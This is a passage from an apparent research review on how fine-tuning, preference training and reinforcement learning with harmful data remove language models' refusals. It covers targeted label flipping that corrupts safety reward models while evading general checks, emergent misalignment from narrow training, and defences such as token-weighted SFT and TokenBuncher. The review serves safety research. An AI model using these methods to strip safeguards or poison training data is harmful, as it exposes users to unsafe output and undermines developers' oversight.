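After training on Dolly, Mistral's answers to requests involving hate speech, excluding refusals, became more toxic on average, and some were extremely toxic. Llama complied more often than before, but the average toxicity of its answers changed little. When a user asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner, Llama made a remark about the economy that scored 0.04 for toxicity, while Mistral wrote a list of insults that scored 0.90. The evaluator counted both as compliance. Dolly is an ordinary instruction dataset, so Mistral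 probably didn't learn the insults from it, and more toxic answers after training don't prove that a model is imitating its training data.

Chance also had a large effect. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, two Llama models trained with the same data and settings complied with 73% and 82% of requests. That gap is as large as the 9-point gain Xu and colleagues got by removing both-unsafe pairs. The models and tests differ, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about gains of that size from single runs.

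### Losing refusals and learning harmful content

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on four chat models from the Llama, GLM, Gemma and Mistral families. Each training example had a harmful question, a harmful answer and a refusal. SFT used only the harmful answers, while DPO and ORPO trained the models to prefer the harmful answer to the refusal. The researchers tested the models on 1,900 unsafe questions and took the majority verdict of three automated judges.

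ORPO, which combines a preference term with SFT on the chosen response, reduced safety the most. Gemma largely resisted the SFT methods but not ORPO. The paper is inconsistent about DPO. It groups DPO with most of the SFT methods in one place and calls it largely ineffective in another.

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activity into the tokens it would produce, to see what had changed inside Gemma. Given a violent question, the later layers of the original model produced tokens such as "apologize" and "sorry". After DPO, they produced hesitant words such as "not" and "sure", but not a harmful answer. After ORPO, they produced words from a harmful answer. The researchers conclude that the preference term weakens refusal and the SFT term supplies the harmful content. They illustrate this with only one question, but the result agrees with the earlier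 analysis of the loss functions.

Before training, the four models were vulnerable to different kinds of harm. Afterwards, those that had become unsafe failed in much the same pattern, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the training data. The shared pattern could be imitation at the level of topics, or it could be a ceiling effect, because models that comply with nearly everything will fail on nearly the same questions.

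The most relevant result for ordinary preference data comes from the researchers' attempts to make the models safe again. They trained Llama and Gemma on 950 pairs from the Peking University safety data, 50 from each of 19 harm categories. This training generally improved the safety of Llama versions that had become very unsafe. But two SFT methods and ORPO reduced the safety of Gemma versions that the harmful training had barely affected. The researchers don't list DPO among the methods that did this.

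The strong reading predicts this for methods that imitate chosen responses. Each pair had a harm category, so at least one of its responses was presumably unsafe. If the sample otherwise resembled the full dataset, about 56% of the chosen responses would then be harmful, as in the D2O training pairs. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't check those responses, and training on unfamiliar but harmless answers might also have weakened Gemma's refusals. Training another copy of Gemma on safe answers to the same prompts would help separate the two explanations.

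### Supervised and reinforcement training on harmful data

Reinforcement learning can remove refusals without giving the model any harmful answers to copy. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared it with SFT, using the same harmful questions and similar computing resources for both. SFT trained the model on a harmful answer to each question. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers, and a reward model gave higher scores to more harmful ones.

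The table shows percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests, and GSM8K contains school-level maths problems. The last column gives the accuracy on harmful questions that require specialist knowledge.

| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | GSM8K | Specialist harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 5.8 | 89.4 | 15.0 |
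| SFT, mild | 22.8 | 30.0 | 87.6 | 30.4 |
| SFT, moderate | 38.3 | 65.5 | 33.2 | 52.1 |
| SFT, strong | 44.0 | 68.1 | 49.4 | 11.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 65.3 |

After reinforcement learning, the model was the most willing to give harmful answers and was still almost as good at maths as before. The results were broadly similar for two other models. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have removed the refusals, leaving the model to answer with its existing abilities.

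Moderate and strong SFT also removed many refusals, but the model became much worse at maths, which was unrelated to the training questions. It may have picked up the examples' way of answering and stopped working through problems as it had before. After strong SFT, it scored lower on the specialist questions than the original model, despite giving harmful answers far more often. A model that imitates poor harmful answers can therefore readily answer harmful requests without giving very good help.

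Feng and colleagues built their reward signal to favour harmful answers. An ordinary preference dataset would produce such a signal only if training on its labels made the reward model score harmful answers above refusals.

### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

If refusing and writing harmful answers depend on different parts of a model, training could change one without the other. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by setting selected parameters, or weights, to zero. They scored each weight $W$ by its effect on a set of harmful responses:

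$$I(W) = W\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{harmful response} \mid \text{prompt})$$

A negative score means that removing the weight should raise the loss, making the harmful response less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They removed at most about 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

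After pruning, the models gave far fewer harmful answers. Even when the researchers had also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. Their general abilities remained largely intact, although they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about finance. Removing weights identified using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers of other kinds, including hate speech. Training on harmful chosen responses about one topic might therefore affect a model's behaviour on others, though the pruning experiments don't test that.

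Refusal depended on largely different weights from those used to write harmful answers, and removing either set left the other ability in place. This supports treating the loss of refusal separately from learning to produce harmful content. A model that can already write a harmful answer doesn't need to learn how from a chosen response.

Fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers. Some of the retrained models copied the structure of the examples but gave no usable information.

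Safety training appears to create much of this separation. Orgad and colleagues examined successive training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Before the DPO stage, pruning reduced harmful answers mostly by making the model refuse. From that stage on, pruning also reduced harmful answers when refusal was disabled. The later checkpoints had also had more training, so DPO may not be the whole cause.

### Emergent misalignment from narrow training

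Emergent misalignment occurs when training on harmful examples in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends the finding to incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, law and personal finance. OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any one of these areas. Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so a response that looks only mildly bad is not necessarily safer to train on.

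Orgad and colleagues found that emergent misalignment depends on different weights from those a model uses to answer harmful requests. Removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow behaviour. Removing the weights used to answer harmful requests didn't have this effect. A model could therefore become more willing to answer harmful requests without becoming broadly misaligned.

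Those experiments used SFT, but Puri and Prakash (2026) tested preference pairs in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They built 1,000 pairs about medicine and 1,000 about finance. In each pair, the chosen response gives plausible but harmful advice, and the rejected response gives sound advice. In one medical pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure. The chosen response says an emergency visit is usually unnecessary, while the rejected one says a doctor must see the child that day.

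Puri and Prakash trained two chat models with SFT on the chosen responses and, separately, with DPO on the pairs. They also trained reward models that other researchers had built from the same chat models. The table shows how often each model favoured harmful advice in 799 new pairs from eight areas. A language model favoured the harmful advice if it assigned that advice the higher average log-probability per token. The ranges cover medical and financial training.

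| Underlying model | Language model before training | SFT | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8% | 54.2–56.1% | 66.8–71.2% | 87.6–97.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.5% | 46.3–47.4% | 30.0–30.9% | 91.5–95.7% |

The paper also gives 95.5% for the Llama reward model after financial training, but its results by area average 97.6%.

Puri and Prakash asked the models general questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. After SFT, between 1.2% and 8% of the written answers were misaligned. After DPO, none of 800 were, even though DPO had shifted Llama's preference towards harmful advice more than SFT had. As in the Manacá experiments, a model could rank one kind of response higher without starting to write it. These questions don't test whether the DPO models gave worse medical or financial advice.

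The pairs also differ from both-unsafe pairs because the rejected response was always sound, so DPO trained the models directly against good advice. The models still gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but they were trained on only 1,000 pairs in one pass, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from longer training.

### Reward models and a small share of bad labels

The reward models in the same experiment were much easier to corrupt. Before the harmful training, the Llama-based model never gave the harmful advice the higher score in the 799 pairs. Afterwards it nearly always did, including in areas such as law and home safety that weren't in its training data. A control model, trained to score the politer of two sound medical answers higher, gave harmful advice the higher score in only 9.5% of pairs.

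A reward model's score is the inner product of its final internal activity with a fixed direction. In the original Llama-based model, the activity for sound and harmful advice differed by an average angle of about 28 degrees. Training on the harmful pairs reduced this to about 4 degrees, and the politeness control reduced it almost as much. The average gap between the two scores fell from 37 points to about 3. After that, a rotation of just over one degree was enough to make harmful advice score higher, and this reversal happened only with the harmful pairs. Puri and Prakash haven't shown that the shrinking is necessary for the reversal.

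A standard test might not reveal the problem. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the two corrupted versions lost 6.6 and 11.0 points but still scored 89.8% and 85.3%. Puri and Prakash didn't train a language model against either version, so they haven't shown that doing so would make a chatbot unsafe.

Their training pairs all had a harmful chosen response. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead changed a small part of a safety dataset with about 102,000 pairs, so most pairs kept their original labels. They trained reward models from two small Llama models on PKU-SafeRLHF and another safety dataset, then measured how often the reward models ranked responses correctly on a safety benchmark.

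Researchers scored each preference pair by using features of a reward model's internal activity to estimate how much safer the chosen response was than the rejected one. They flipped the labels of the pairs with the clearest safety difference in one set of runs and removed the lowest-scoring pairs in another.

| Change to the training data | Safety score, 1B model | Safety score, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
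| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 5% of labels flipped at random | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| 0.5% of labels flipped, clearest safety difference | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| 5% of labels flipped, clearest safety difference | 71.8 | 75.1 |
| 4% of pairs removed at random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| 4% of pairs removed, lowest safety scores | 94.2 | 96.5 |

Flipping about 500 selected labels did far more damage than flipping about 5,000 at random. Scores for ordinary conversation hardly changed after the selected flips, so a developer who checked only general quality could miss the damage. As in the SafeDPO experiments, the number of harmful chosen responses seems to matter less than which responses they were chosen over.

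Removing the lowest-scoring pairs improved the safety scores by less than 2 points. Many of those pairs may contain two unsafe responses, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many do. The gain is consistent with the weak reading, but the scores measure how reward models rank responses, not what a trained chatbot writes.

### Filtering or counteracting harmful examples

The simplest defence is to remove harmful examples before training, as the filters in the earlier preference experiments did. But a filter that classifies whole examples can miss harmful text within an otherwise useful one. Other defences act during training, for instance by keeping the model close to a safe version of itself or by limiting which parameters can change.

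An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, designed a version of SFT that learns less from the harmful parts of an example. It uses two frozen reference models, one safe and one whose safety training no longer works. If the unsafe model finds a token much more likely than the safe one does, the method treats the token as harmful. With a small $\beta$, it multiplies the ordinary SFT update for each token by approximately

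$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{2\,p_{\mathrm{safe}}}{p_{\mathrm{safe}} + p_{\mathrm{unsafe}}}\right)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{safe}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{unsafe}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give the token. If both give it the same probability, training proceeds normally. If the safe model gives it 0.01 and the unsafe model 0.20, the update has about a tenth of its usual strength. An and colleagues found that the strongest suppression fell on the first tokens of harmful responses, where a model commits itself to answering.

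The same idea could reduce imitation in SFT on chosen responses, or in the SFT term of methods such as ORPO, without discarding whole pairs. But An and colleagues developed it for ordinary fine-tuning, and it needs a reference model that already behaves safely. It also only reduces how much a model learns from a harmful response, and doesn't provide a refusal to learn instead.

TokenBuncher, the defence that Feng and colleagues propose, protects a model before anyone tries to retrain it. Reinforcement learning needs a model to give varied answers so that it can reward some more than others. Feng and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the training signal:

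$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\| \le C\sqrt{\bar H(\pi_\theta)}$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\bar H$ is the entropy, or variability, of the model's answers, and $C$ is a constant. If the model nearly always gives the same refusal to a harmful request, the training has almost nothing to reinforce. TokenBuncher trains the model towards this state. It also adds noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens, so that pushing the model away from its refusal tends to produce gibberish.

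After harmful reinforcement learning with any of four algorithms, the protected Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to at most 1.25% of HarmBench requests, compared with 43% to 46% without protection. With four defences designed against harmful supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 27% to 49%. The protected model still complied with 96% of safe prompts in XSTest, down from 98.4%. When the harmful training requests differed more from those used to build the defence, its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose to 13.5%.

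Feng and colleagues also ran DPO on a protected model using 10,000 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF and then repeated the harmful reinforcement learning. The model gave no harmful answers on HarmBench and very few on StrongREJECT, so DPO on an ordinary preference dataset hadn't removed the protection. But few chosen responses in single-turn HH-RLHF seem to be harmful, so the result may not hold for PKU-SafeRLHF.
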